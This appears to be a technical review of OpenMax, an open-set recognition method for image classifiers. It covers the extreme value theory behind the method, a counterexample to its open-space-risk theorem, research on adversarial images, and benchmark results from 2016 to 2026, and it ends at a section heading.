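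### Two theorems about extreme values

Leonard Tippett, one of the founders of extreme value theory, came to the subject by studying cotton thread, whose strength depends on its weakest fibre. In *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks*, Sagar, Subhash and colleagues (2024) compare the theory's main result to the central limit theorem. Just as averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, their maxima tend towards one of three other distributions.

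The first theorem concerns block maxima. Take $n$ independent draws from the same distribution and keep only the largest, $M_n$. If some rescaling of $M_n$ settles down to a non-trivial distribution as $n$ grows, that distribution has the form

$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

where $\mu$ is the location, $\sigma$ the scale and $\xi$ the shape. This is the generalised extreme value distribution. To fit it, a statistician divides the data into blocks and uses the maximum of each.

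The second theorem concerns exceedances. Choose a high threshold $u$, keep every value above it, and let $y$ be the amount by which a value exceeds $u$. Under the same conditions, as $u$ rises, the distribution of $y$ approaches the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$H(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\bar\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The shape $\xi$ is the same in both theorems and depends on the tail of the original distribution.

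| Original distribution | Largest value in a block | Excess over a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail ($\xi > 0$) | Fréchet | generalised Pareto with a heavy tail |
| Light tail ($\xi = 0$) | Gumbel | exponential |
| Tail with a finite upper limit ($\xi < 0$) | reversed Weibull | generalised Pareto with an upper limit |

The Weibull distribution in this table is reversed because it describes maxima that approach an upper bound. The ordinary Weibull distribution describes minima that approach a lower bound, such as the strength of the weakest fibre. Sagar and colleagues illustrate the difference with exponential variables, whose minimum follows a Weibull distribution and whose maximum follows a Gumbel distribution.

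### The four premises

The case for OpenMax combines these ideas into four premises:

1. The activation vectors of each known class cluster around one mean.
2. The distance from that mean indicates how unfamiliar an input is.
3. The largest distances within a class follow a Weibull distribution, so $F$ turns a distance into a probability.
4. Revising the logits with $F$ ensures that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk.

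### One mean per class

Geng and colleagues plotted handwritten characters and found that some classes, including the digits 1 and 5, form several separate clusters. A single mean for such a class falls between the clusters, possibly where there are no examples.

In a hypothetical case, half the training pictures of baseballs show the ball on a desk and produce logits of (9, 6, 0) for "baseball", "desk" and "pitcher". The other half show it in a game and produce (9, 0, 6). The mean is (9, 3, 3), which is 4.2 away from every training picture. OpenMax would still treat an unknown input with logits (9, 3, 3) as a perfect match for "baseball", because it measures only the distance from the mean, which is zero.

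Bendale and Boult anticipated the objection, calling the single mean a first approximation and suggesting it may be good enough for a well-trained network. A shark with open jaws looks very different from a shark seen from the side, but if the network recognises both as sharks, the scores for related classes should be similar too. This argument is an intuition, and it depends on how well the network has learned to ignore the viewpoint.

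Geng and colleagues report Hassen and Chan's objection that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not directly train a network to place examples near their class mean. Hassen and Chan instead trained a network specifically to keep members of the same class close together and different classes apart.

### Distance as a measure of novelty

Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. Since softmax depends only on differences between logits, adding the same constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not constrain distance in that direction. For example, two pictures of the same class could produce the activation vectors (9, 4, 2) and (109, 104, 102), which are 173 apart but have the same loss.

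Ordinary training probably limits the damage. In plain gradient descent, the updates to the final layer's weights cancel out when summed over the classes, because the predicted probabilities and the correct labels each add up to 1. The sum of the weights therefore stays at its starting value, which is usually close to zero, so the average logit of any input usually stays close to zero too. Some optimisers, such as Adam, scale each weight's step separately, which breaks the exact cancellation.

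A second difficulty is that cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. An input with logits (18, 8, 4) has a lower loss than one at a class mean of (9, 4, 2), but it is about 10 away from that mean, and OpenMax may reject it. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) makes a related objection to the theory. It argues that the assumption that class membership falls in every direction away from the data holds for only a few shallow models. It therefore redefines open space as the region where a class's activation is weaker than for the known training examples, with some margin, which means that an input with an unusually strong activation is not in open space.

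The more basic problem is that training on known classes does not force unknown ones to land far from them. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls direct control of an infinite open space nearly impossible. Its method trains the network to keep examples from negative classes at least a set distance from the known classes. This makes distance meaningful for the negatives used in training, but unknown classes unlike those negatives may still land close to a known class.

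The evidence that unknown inputs lie far from the class means is empirical. They tend to produce weaker and flatter logits, which usually puts them away from the means, but unknowns that resemble a known class may lie close to that class's mean.

### The Weibull fit

OpenMax fits a Weibull distribution to the $\eta$ largest distances in each class. These distances are values above a threshold, not maxima of separate blocks, so the second theorem applies and the distribution should be a generalised Pareto. In *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, Vignotto and Engelke (2018) raised the same objection against the Extreme Value Machine, a later method that Boult co-developed. That method fits the $k$ most extreme distances for each training example.

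OpenMax also uses the ordinary Weibull distribution, which is bounded below but not above. Even if Bendale and Boult had used block maxima, the limiting distribution under the first theorem would have been a Fréchet, a Gumbel or a reversed Weibull, not an ordinary Weibull.

The Extreme Value Machine is better justified on this second point. As Geng and colleagues explain, it models half the smallest distances from a training example to members of other classes, which serve as margins. Distances cannot fall below zero, so a Weibull distribution is a natural choice for their minima. Vignotto and Engelke dispute even this, because well-separated classes have a minimum distance above zero. Either way, the argument does not apply to OpenMax, which models the largest distances.

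Other researchers have used the generalised Pareto distribution from the start. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) uses it because the alternative requires choosing among three distributions in advance and dividing the data into blocks.

Using the wrong distribution may do little harm. If the tail is exponential, the generalised Pareto distribution is $1 - e^{-y/\bar\sigma}$, which is also a Weibull distribution with shape $\kappa = 1$. For other tails, the two differ most at extreme distances, where OpenMax is least sensitive to the difference. For example, at an excess of 10 with a scale of 1, a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto with $\xi = 0.5$ gives a cumulative probability of 0.97, and an exponential gives 0.99995. The estimated chance of a still larger distance differs by a factor of about 600, but the amount OpenMax removes from the logit differs by less than 3%.

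A more practical problem is that $F$ describes a position within the tail, which is a small part of the class. In the ImageNet class with 1,224 correctly classified pictures and a tail of 20, an input with $F = 0.5$ is further out than about half of the tail, and only about 0.8% of the 1,224 pictures are further out than the input. With $\alpha = 10$, the leading class would lose 45% of its logit. Whether that is reasonable depends on how common unknown inputs are and how often they land at that distance. The fit uses only known examples, so it can't account for either. $F$ is therefore better understood as an atypicality score between 0 and 1 than as the probability that an input is unknown.

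The tail size is also arbitrary. Geng and colleagues point out that extreme value theory offers no principled way to choose it. The theorems are exact only in the limit of large samples, and Sagar and colleagues warn that they may be inaccurate for very small ones.

None of this affects the claim about open space risk, which requires only that $F$ rises towards 1 with distance, as many other functions would.

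### Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, Bendale and Boult state that a deep network with OpenMax is an open-set recognition function. In their proof, $1 - F$ is a compact abating probability because it falls as distance rises. OpenMax takes a weighted combination of these probabilities across classes, and two theorems from their 2014 paper then imply that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk in activation space.

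The first of those earlier theorems concerns a weighted sum of compact abating probabilities, $\sum_j c_j M_j(x)$, with every weight $c_j$ between 0 and 1. Each $M_j$ has a threshold that confines it to a limited region. The union of these finitely many regions is also limited, and a suitable threshold on the sum can make the open space risk as small as desired.

In OpenMax, the logits take the place of the weights, because the unknown output receives

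$$\hat z_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha} \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_i\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ and $F_i$ belong to the class in place $i$. Logits are not fixed weights between 0 and 1. They change with every input, and they can be negative.

As a counterexample, suppose there are three classes and $\alpha = 3$, so the rank weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Suppose also that an input has logits (5, −50, −50). With the class means from the earlier worked example, this input is 75 away from the mean of A and even further from the others, so every $F$ is practically 1.

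| Output | Original logit | Revised logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.7 |
| B | −50 | −33.3 |
| C | −50 | −50 |
| Unknown | none | 3.3 − 16.7 = −13.3 |

Class A now leads "unknown" by 15 and has a probability of 0.9999997, so OpenMax accepts the input even though it is about as atypical as OpenMax's own measure allows. The lead grows in proportion to the distance, reaching 150 at (50, −500, −500), so no threshold on the probability of "unknown" can prevent this. The heavier rank weights found in OpenMax code, here 1, 2/3 and 1/3, do not help either, since they give A a logit of 0 and "unknown" a logit of −45.

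The same thing happens in many other directions. With $\alpha = 3$ and every $F$ equal to 1, class A beats "unknown" whenever the second-highest logit is less than the negative of the highest. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a cone that widens without limit, so as the ball $S_o$ grows, almost all of the region labelled as A is open space, and the open space risk approaches 100%.

The guarantee does hold if the top $\alpha$ logits are all non-negative and $\alpha$ is at least 3. Far from every mean, the leading class keeps at most a third of its logit, and at least two thirds goes to "unknown". A similar calculation shows no lower-ranked class can overtake "unknown". A suitable threshold therefore confines the known classes to a limited region.

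In a network with 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 10$, this condition is plausible. OpenMax revises only the 10 largest logits, which will usually be positive even if the average logit is zero. In a network with three classes and $\alpha = 3$, it revises all three logits. If their average is zero, at least one must be negative unless all three are zero.

A negative logit breaks the proof but does not always lead to a wrong decision. If three logits sum to zero, the second-highest can't be lower than minus half the highest, which rules out the counterexample. Plain gradient descent tends to keep the sum near zero, but OpenMax does not check for this. Adding 50 to each logit in the counterexample gives (55, 0, 0), which has the same softmax output, but OpenMax now assigns 36.7 to "unknown" and 18.3 to A, and rejects the input. The theorem therefore depends on an additive constant that cross-entropy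 leaves undetermined.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so no real picture can produce arbitrarily distant logits, but this defence of OpenMax would apply equally to ordinary softmax. Bendale and Boult reject it for softmax because fooling images reach high confidence within the possible range.

Bendale and Boult gave warnings in an earlier paper, from 2014, that also apply to OpenMax. They wrote that their theorems were "not a license to claim that algorithms, with rejection, manage open space risk". They also cautioned against using softmax when unknown classes are possible, because it can give the nearest known class a probability near 1 even for a point far from all the known classes. OpenMax still ends with softmax and relies on the unknown output to prevent this. They added that even where a threshold eliminates open space risk, the classifier may have little or no ability to generalise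 to new examples of the known classes.

### From activation space to pixels

Theorem 1 limits risk only in activation space. Bendale and Boult chose that space because a tiny change in pixels can produce a large change in activations, and they wanted manipulated images to become outliers. But a limited region of activation space can correspond to an enormous variety of images.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which an ImageNet classifier reduces to 1,000 logits. Very different pictures can therefore share the same logits, and OpenMax treats them identically. For example, if a picture of static produces the mean activation vector of "goldfish", OpenMax accepts it as a typical goldfish.

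The second theorem from 2014 extends a limit on open space risk back to the space before a transformation, but only if the transformation is linear, and a deep network is not linear. Bendale and Boult note that even in the linear case, a small remaining risk can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions lost, which would be almost 150,000 here.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered almost invisibly to make a network misclassify it. Bendale and Boult show a picture of a hammerhead shark that the network classified as a scuba diver after such a change. OpenMax rejected the altered picture, but after a slight blur, OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. They argue that to pass OpenMax, an adversarial image needs the right relative scores for 999 other classes as well as a high score for the target class.

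"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" concedes that OpenMax's protection against adversarial images fails when the target is a similar class. A hammerhead altered to look like a great white shark would pass, because the two classes have similar mean activation vectors. The paper leaves adversarial images out of its main experiments because the result would depend mostly on the choice of class pairs.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) later tested the protection in *Adversarial Robustness*. They altered 12 images to attack GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, with either softmax or OpenMax as its last step. Eight were ordinary photographs, two were patterned fooling images and two were random noise. For each image, they targeted every possible wrong class, 999 or 1,000 in all. They changed the pixels step by step to bring the logits closer to a chosen vector, and counted the attack as a failure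 if the network did not output the target class within 500 steps.

One kind of vector was crude, with 100 for the target class and −100 for every other class. The other was the target class's mean activation vector, which OpenMax also uses to represent the class.

| Vector the attack aimed for | Success against softmax, by image | Success against OpenMax, by image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for the target, −100 for the rest | 99.0% to 100% | 64.5% to 91.0% |
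| Mean activation vector of the target | 95.0% to 100% | 94.7% to 100% |

OpenMax resisted the crude attack better than softmax, though most attempts still succeeded. It gave no measurable advantage against the second attack. Rozsa and colleagues also compared how closely the altered images resembled the originals, counting failed attacks as zero, and found no significant difference between softmax and OpenMax ($p = 0.741$). An attacker with access to the network and knowledge of the class means could therefore easily copy the relative scores of 999 other classes. Rozsa and colleagues expect that averaging the activations of a few correctly classified pictures would work about as well as using the class means.

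The test did not include the threshold $\varepsilon$. In one example, OpenMax classified a stingray correctly with a probability of 92.2%, then labelled the altered picture a goldfish with a probability of 28.9%. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the altered picture. But the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and an attacker could keep altering the picture until the probability was higher.

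The crude vector is a counterexample to Theorem 1. With $\alpha = 10$ and every $F$ equal to 1, the target class keeps a logit of 10 and "unknown" receives 90 − 360 = −270, so OpenMax would accept an image that produced exactly this vector. The failed attacks must have produced vectors far from this one. This is unsurprising if training keeps the average logit near zero, because the average of this vector is −99.8.

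### A later attempt at provable rejection

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) also uses extreme value theory to reject inputs, but its method, SPADE, avoids several of OpenMax's problems. SPADE measures the distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest training example in the predicted class, so a class can have several clusters. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the distances above a threshold and rejects an input if its distance is too large. It does not redistribute logits, so negative logits cannot interfere.

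For adversarial images, Atienza and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much an attacker has to change a training picture. Suppose that members of two classes are at least $g$ apart in the network's feature space with high probability, and that SPADE accepts inputs up to a distance $a$. A successful attack then needs a change of at least

$$\varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \ge \frac{g - a}{K}$$

with a probability set by the user. $K$ limits how strongly the network can magnify a change, so that altering the picture by some amount moves its features by at most $K$ times as much. The reasoning is that the altered picture has to travel from its own class to within $a$ of another, and each unit of change in the pixels moves it by at most $K$.

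The proof assumes that such a $K$ exists, and the result is only useful if $K$ is small. With $g = 1$ and $a = 0.4$, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.3 if $K$ is 2, but at least 0.0006 if $K$ is 1,000. The classes also have to be well separated, because if $g$ is smaller than $a$, the limit is negative and rules out no attacks. Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the gap is positive at useful confidence levels, and they leave it to experiments.

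SPADE's guarantee depends on defining out-of-distribution inputs as those whose distance from the training examples in feature space is extreme compared with the distances among those examples. SPADE can reliably reject these inputs because it tests for exactly this property. A beagle that the network places among the pugs does not meet the definition, so the guarantee does not cover it.

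## OpenMax on open-set and out-of-distribution benchmarks since 2016

OpenMax clearly outperformed softmax thresholding in the experiment that introduced it. In later benchmarks with better-trained networks, the two methods mostly performed similarly, but OpenMax did worse on unknowns that resemble the known classes.

### The original experiment

Bendale and Boult tested AlexNet on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 showed the 1,000 ImageNet classes the network had learned, and 15,000 came from 360 classes that the 2010 ImageNet competition included but the 2012 one did not. The remaining 15,000 were fooling images, 15 for each known class.

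OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than unmodified AlexNet. These differences are 4.3% and 12.3% of the 80,000 test images. AlexNet classifies about 57% of known images correctly and cannot reject any image, so it gets roughly 28,600 right. That puts thresholded softmax at about 34,900 and OpenMax at about 38,400, or 48%.

The two percentages do not seem to be differences in F-measure, although they appear under a plot of it. Under Bendale and Boult's definition, a network with 57% accuracy that accepts every unknown input has an F-measure of about 0.53. OpenMax reached 0.595, about 0.07 higher. The slab method of Scheirer and colleagues, trained on the same logits, reached 0.407.

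Half of the unknown inputs were fooling images, which favours OpenMax. Its net gain over the unmodified network is smaller than the number of fooling images, so in principle the whole gain could have come from them. Bendale and Boult also plotted the two kinds of unknown input separately, and OpenMax beat softmax on both. But they acknowledge that "fooling rejection is much stronger than open set rejection", because many of the 360 unknown classes are closely related to known ones. Some of these plots compare the methods at the same threshold $\varepsilon$, which is stricter for OpenMax.

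Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax using sample images from outside the known classes. They kept test images out of the tuning, but they do not describe keeping the unknown classes separate. If the samples came from the same 360 classes used as unknowns in testing, those classes were negative (already used in tuning) rather than unknown. They also tuned the softmax threshold, so this matters less for the comparison than for the absolute scores.

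### Small images and short training

Most open-set papers after 2018 used a set of small-image benchmarks that Lawrence Neal and colleagues introduced that year. Researchers randomly divide a dataset's classes into known and unknown, train a small network on the known classes, and measure AUROC over five such splits. Neal and colleagues also proposed a method that generates images resembling the training data but belonging to none of the known classes, and uses them to train an extra output.

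Vaze and colleagues collected the AUROC scores in the table, and those in the last column come from their own, longer training. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of objects and animals, and TinyImageNet contains downsized images from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Maximum softmax | OpenMax | Neal and colleagues | Maximum logit, longer training |
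|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 handwritten digits | the other 4 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| 6 digits from house numbers | the other 4 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 97.1 |
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | the other 4 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 93.6 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 97.9 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 96.5 |
| 20 from TinyImageNet | the other 180 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.6 | 83.0 |
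| Average | | 79.0 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 94.6 |

OpenMax beat softmax on four of the six benchmarks and lost on two, averaging 0.3 points higher. In Vaze and colleagues' own softmax runs, AUROC typically varied by about a point between splits of the same dataset, so most of these differences are too small to mean much. Generative OpenMax, the variant that trains on synthetic unknowns, averaged 79.7.

The last column shows how much poor training lowered the scores of all these methods. Vaze and colleagues found from the published code that Neal and colleagues had trained every model for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training for 100 epochs, with no other refinement, raised the maximum softmax score on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 68.9%. This 11-point gain is far larger than any difference between OpenMax and softmax in the table.

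Vaze and colleagues then trained for 600 epochs, varied the training images more, and improved the learning-rate schedule. With these changes, the maximum softmax score averaged 92.8% across the six benchmarks. Switching to the maximum logit raised the average to 94.6%. The training changes therefore account for about 14 of the 15.6 points gained.

Better training can also reverse the ranking of methods. Neal and colleagues' method originally beat softmax by 1.8 points on average. After Vaze and colleagues retrained it with similar improvements, it averaged 86.6%, about 6 points below softmax. They did not retrain OpenMax, so this experiment doesn't show how it would have performed on the better networks.

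### Accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones

Vaze and colleagues argue that these gains arise because networks that classify known classes well also tend to reject unknown ones well. They tested softmax and two versions of ARPL, a method that learns a point for each class to represent everything outside it and scores an input by its distance from these points. After training on the small-image benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC.

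Some of that correlation must come from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from other digits. But accuracy and AUROC also rose together on TinyImageNet alone, with a correlation of 0.93, as Vaze and colleagues improved their training step by step.

Across networks of many designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family of image classifiers, it was at least 0.99 for both. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports a similar relationship for video classifiers with few examples per class.

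Vaze and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that a more accurate network tends to have better-calibrated probabilities, so a low probability is a more reliable sign that the image is unknown. The second is that training encourages longer feature vectors for easy examples, where they reduce the loss, but not for ambiguous ones, where they increase the loss if the network is confidently wrong. Known images therefore end up with longer vectors on average, while unknown images tend to have shorter ones, as ambiguous images do. This is one reason the maximum logit works better than softmax.

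Accuracy is only part of the explanation, since a training technique can evidently affect rejection in ways that accuracy doesn't capture. In one step on TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6.

OpenMax's original lead, measured with AlexNet, is weak evidence of how much it would help better networks. AlexNet misclassified more than 40% of ImageNet pictures from known classes, and OpenMax may have gained partly by compensating for weaknesses that later networks do not have.

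### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also questioned whether the small-image benchmarks measure recognition of new categories. A network trained only on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks might reject a bee because it belongs to a new category, or merely because its colours and textures are different. With only four known classes, the network has little from which to learn what counts as a category.

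The Semantic Shift Benchmark uses larger sets of known classes and grades the unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. Of its four parts, one covers only birds, one only cars and one only aircraft. For aircraft, the easy unknowns come from manufacturers absent from the training data. The harder ones share a manufacturer with a known aircraft, and the hardest are variants from the same family as a known aircraft, such as another version of the Airbus A330.

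The fourth part uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known. Its unknowns come from a larger version of ImageNet, which arranges its categories in a tree, with "elephant" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Vaze and colleagues added up the distances in the tree from each candidate class to all the known classes, then chose 1,000 distant classes as easy unknowns and 1,000 close ones as hard.

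| Known classes | Maximum logit, easy unknowns | Maximum logit, hard unknowns | ARPL, easy unknowns | ARPL, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 aircraft variants | 90.7 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 77.7 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.7 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.0 |

The maximum logit scored best on aircraft, and ARPL scored best on ImageNet by a narrow margin. Both scored between 5 and 10 points lower when the unknown classes were harder. Vaze and colleagues did not run OpenMax here either, but the hard ImageNet classes later became part of the OpenOOD benchmark, which includes results for OpenMax.

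### OpenOOD

The first version of OpenOOD, released in 2022, compared OpenMax with softmax on the same trained networks. Yang and colleagues ran four open-set tests in the style of Neal and colleagues. OpenMax scored higher than softmax on handwritten digits, 97.3% to 96.2%, but lower on the other three datasets. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100 with 50 known and 50 unknown classes, where OpenMax scored 70.9% and softmax 81.0%. On average, OpenMax scored 80.6%, softmax 83.9% and the maximum logit 85.3%. KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, scored 85.5%, the highest of the methods that needed no retraining.

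Yang and colleagues also reported accuracy on CIFAR-100's known classes, which was 77.1% for softmax and 56.1% for OpenMax. Unlike methods that only add a score, OpenMax can change the predicted label. The results come from single runs, and the 21-point loss may be due more to the settings or the implementation than to the method itself.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *OpenOOD v1.5* with cleaner data. They used three training runs for every dataset except the full ImageNet. They list the same accuracy on known classes for OpenMax as for the unmodified network, so either the implementation changed or they measured accuracy before OpenMax revised the logits. The table gives AUROC. ImageNet-1K is the usual set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it.

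| Known classes | Near: OpenMax | Near: softmax | Difference | Far: OpenMax | Far: softmax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.62 | 88.03 | −0.41 | 89.62 | 90.73 | −1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.41 | 80.27 | −3.86 | 79.48 | 77.76 | +1.72 |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.27 | 83.34 | −3.07 | 90.20 | 90.13 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet-1K | 74.77 | 76.02 | −1.25 | 89.26 | 85.23 | +4.03 |

OpenMax performs worse than softmax on near unknowns in all four tests and better on far unknowns in three. Its advantage on far unknowns for ImageNet-200 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the two methods are effectively tied there.

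This pattern fits the way OpenMax works. An image of a surface texture may produce an unusual combination of logits, but an unfamiliar breed of dog is likely to produce a typical one. The network may also give two known breeds similar probabilities for the unfamiliar dog, which lowers the maximum softmax score. OpenMax can raise that score again by reducing the runner-up's logit, as it did with the subway train it labelled a streetcar. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

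OpenMax beat softmax on far unknowns, but the maximum logit, which needs no class means or Weibull fits, beat OpenMax with CIFAR-10 (scoring 91.10%), ImageNet-200 (91.11%) and ImageNet-1K (89.57%). Among the 19 methods that work on an already trained network and have ImageNet-1K results, OpenMax ranked 9th on near unknowns and 11th on far ones. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score, came first on both, with 78.17% and 95.74%. But no method came first on every benchmark, and ASH did worse than OpenMax on CIFAR-10.

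### What counts as near on ImageNet

OpenMax's lead of 4 points on far unknowns is hard to compare with earlier results because the two versions of OpenOOD group the ImageNet test sets differently. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist (plant and animal photographs) and OpenImage-O (varied everyday photographs) from the near group to the far group. In the first version, OpenMax scored below softmax on both groups, with 66.0% against 69.3% on near unknowns and 84.9% against 86.2% on far ones.

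Zhang and colleagues explain that with 1,000 diverse known classes, it is difficult to say which unknown classes are close in meaning. They therefore grouped the datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors, so on ImageNet, "near" in the table above means "hard to detect". The two near datasets are the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and NINCO, a collection of 5,879 hand-checked images.

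The images available for tuning may also affect the results. OpenOOD can choose a method's settings using a separate sample of unknown images. On both ImageNet tests, that sample comes from OpenImage-O, which version 1.5 classes as far, so any tuning there favours far unknowns. This can't explain why OpenMax did worse than softmax on near unknowns on CIFAR-100, where the sample comes from TinyImageNet, a near dataset.

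The old far group consisted mainly of textures and handwritten digits. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023) give separate scores for the two in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. OpenMax beat softmax on digits, by 90.9% to 89.8%, but lost on textures, by 78.9% to 82.5%. Its advantage therefore depends on the dataset, even when the images are plainly different from the training data. Their method, HEAT, which estimates how common an input's features are among the training data, averaged 99.4% on the two.

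The old near group also contained ImageNet-O, on which a method's AUROC can fall below the 50% expected from chance. Dan Hendrycks and other colleagues built it by collecting images outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and keeping those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. Yang and colleagues also tested their methods on a ResNet-50.

Suppose a network gives 70% of known pictures a top probability above 0.8, and a researcher collects only unknown pictures that score above 0.8. Most of the remaining 30% of known pictures will rank below every unknown one, and many of the others may too. A method that relies on the network's confidence can therefore do worse than random guessing. This selection also affects OpenMax because it uses the same logits, though its distance measure may offset some of the effect.

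A score below 50% on ImageNet-O therefore means that a method shares the mistakes used to choose the images, not that it usually ranks unknown images above known ones. Version 1.5 leaves ImageNet-O out of its main near and far groups.

### Image comparisons from 2025 and 2026

OpenMax now mostly serves as a baseline for newer methods. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) compared nine methods on pictures of African and Swedish animals. The table gives the AUROC of six of them.

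| Method | African wildlife | Swedish wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| PostMax | 94.21 | 80.62 |
| ViM | 93.52 | 94.27 |
| Agreement between class means and logits | 93.41 | 95.35 |
| Maximum softmax | 93.13 | 91.22 |
| NNGuide | 92.85 | 97.82 |
| OpenMax | 92.50 | 91.61 |

OpenMax ranked eighth of nine on the African pictures and fourth on the Swedish ones, within a point of softmax on both. The two methods differed more in their false-positive rates at 95% true positives. OpenMax did worse on the African pictures, accepting 25% of unknown animals against 19% for softmax, but better on the Swedish ones, accepting 21% against 29%.

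The top methods changed even more between the datasets. PostMax came first on the African pictures but fell more than 10 points behind OpenMax on the Swedish ones. NNGuide, which adjusts a confidence score by the input's similarity to nearby training examples, came first on the Swedish pictures by more than 2 points but did little better than OpenMax on the African ones. Of the strong methods, the most consistent were ViM and the paper's own, which checks whether the nearest class mean and the logits indicate the same class.

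All four of these methods combine the logits with information from the feature layer before them. OpenMax measures distance in only one of the two, and its results suggest that the other layer contains useful information. Using class means does not seem to be OpenMax's weakness, since the paper's own method also uses them.

A larger comparison by van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, suggests that the length of the feature vector matters. They combined five training methods with five ways of scoring a network's outputs: maximum softmax, maximum logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST. They used small CIFAR images and three ImageNet tests of increasing difficulty.

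PostMax divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector and converts the result with a generalised Pareto distribution. GHOST adjusts the highest logit by how far the input's features deviate from those typical of the predicted class. Van den Bergh and colleagues class PostMax, GHOST and the maximum logit as "magnitude-aware" scores, but not OpenMax or maximum softmax. They found that magnitude-aware scores generally did best, except after certain kinds of training.

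OpenMax is excluded, even though Euclidean distance depends on vector length, because it penalises unusually strong responses as well as weak ones. If unknown inputs mainly have short vectors, a method gains by treating strong and weak responses differently, as the maximum logit does.

The exceptions involve negative classes. Some training methods, including the one Dhamija and colleagues proposed, teach the network to give negative examples short feature vectors. This works well on CIFAR, where the negatives look little like the known classes. On the harder ImageNet tests, the negatives resemble some known classes, so the network shortens the vectors of those classes too and tends to reject them along with the unknowns. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse, and point out that no score applied afterwards can restore the lost information.

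Their best results came from a simpler approach that trains an extra output on the negative classes and then applies a magnitude-aware score. They also conclude that when training uses negative classes, small-image tests do not predict results on large datasets. This is a reason to give little weight to small-image rankings of such methods, even recent ones.

### Applied fields

Researchers still use OpenMax outside ordinary image classification. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compares it with other methods for tracing a synthetic image to the model that generated it when some of the generators are unknown.

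*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) identifies drones by their radio signals. It proposes a modified OpenMax, IG-OpenMax, and compares it with the classical and generative versions using the same feature extraction. IG-OpenMax recognised unknown drones better without losing accuracy on the known ones, for which the full system reached 95.12%. In this field, at least, researchers still try to improve OpenMax as well as use it as a baseline.

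In intrusion detection, an unknown class is a type of attack the system has never encountered. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) tests its method on three datasets from industrial control systems, treating half of the classes in each as unknown. Nearly a decade after OpenMax appeared, the paper lists it among five "state-of-the-art" baselines, alongside PostMax.

The design of that test limits what it can show about new attacks. A fifth of the examples from each "unknown" class go into the validation set and the rest go into the test set. Any method tuned on the validation set is therefore tuned on the same types of attack it later has to reject, so the "unknown" classes are negative classes. A system in use would have no examples of a new attack to tune on.

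*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity, notes that researchers developed and tested most of these methods on images. It says that simple scores are still competitive in recent comparisons, and that those that respond to feature length are strong baselines. This ranking needs separate testing on radio signals, network traffic and brain recordings, because it depends on whether unknown inputs in those fields also produce shorter feature vectors.

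## How the choice of measure and of unknown classes changes OpenMax's rank

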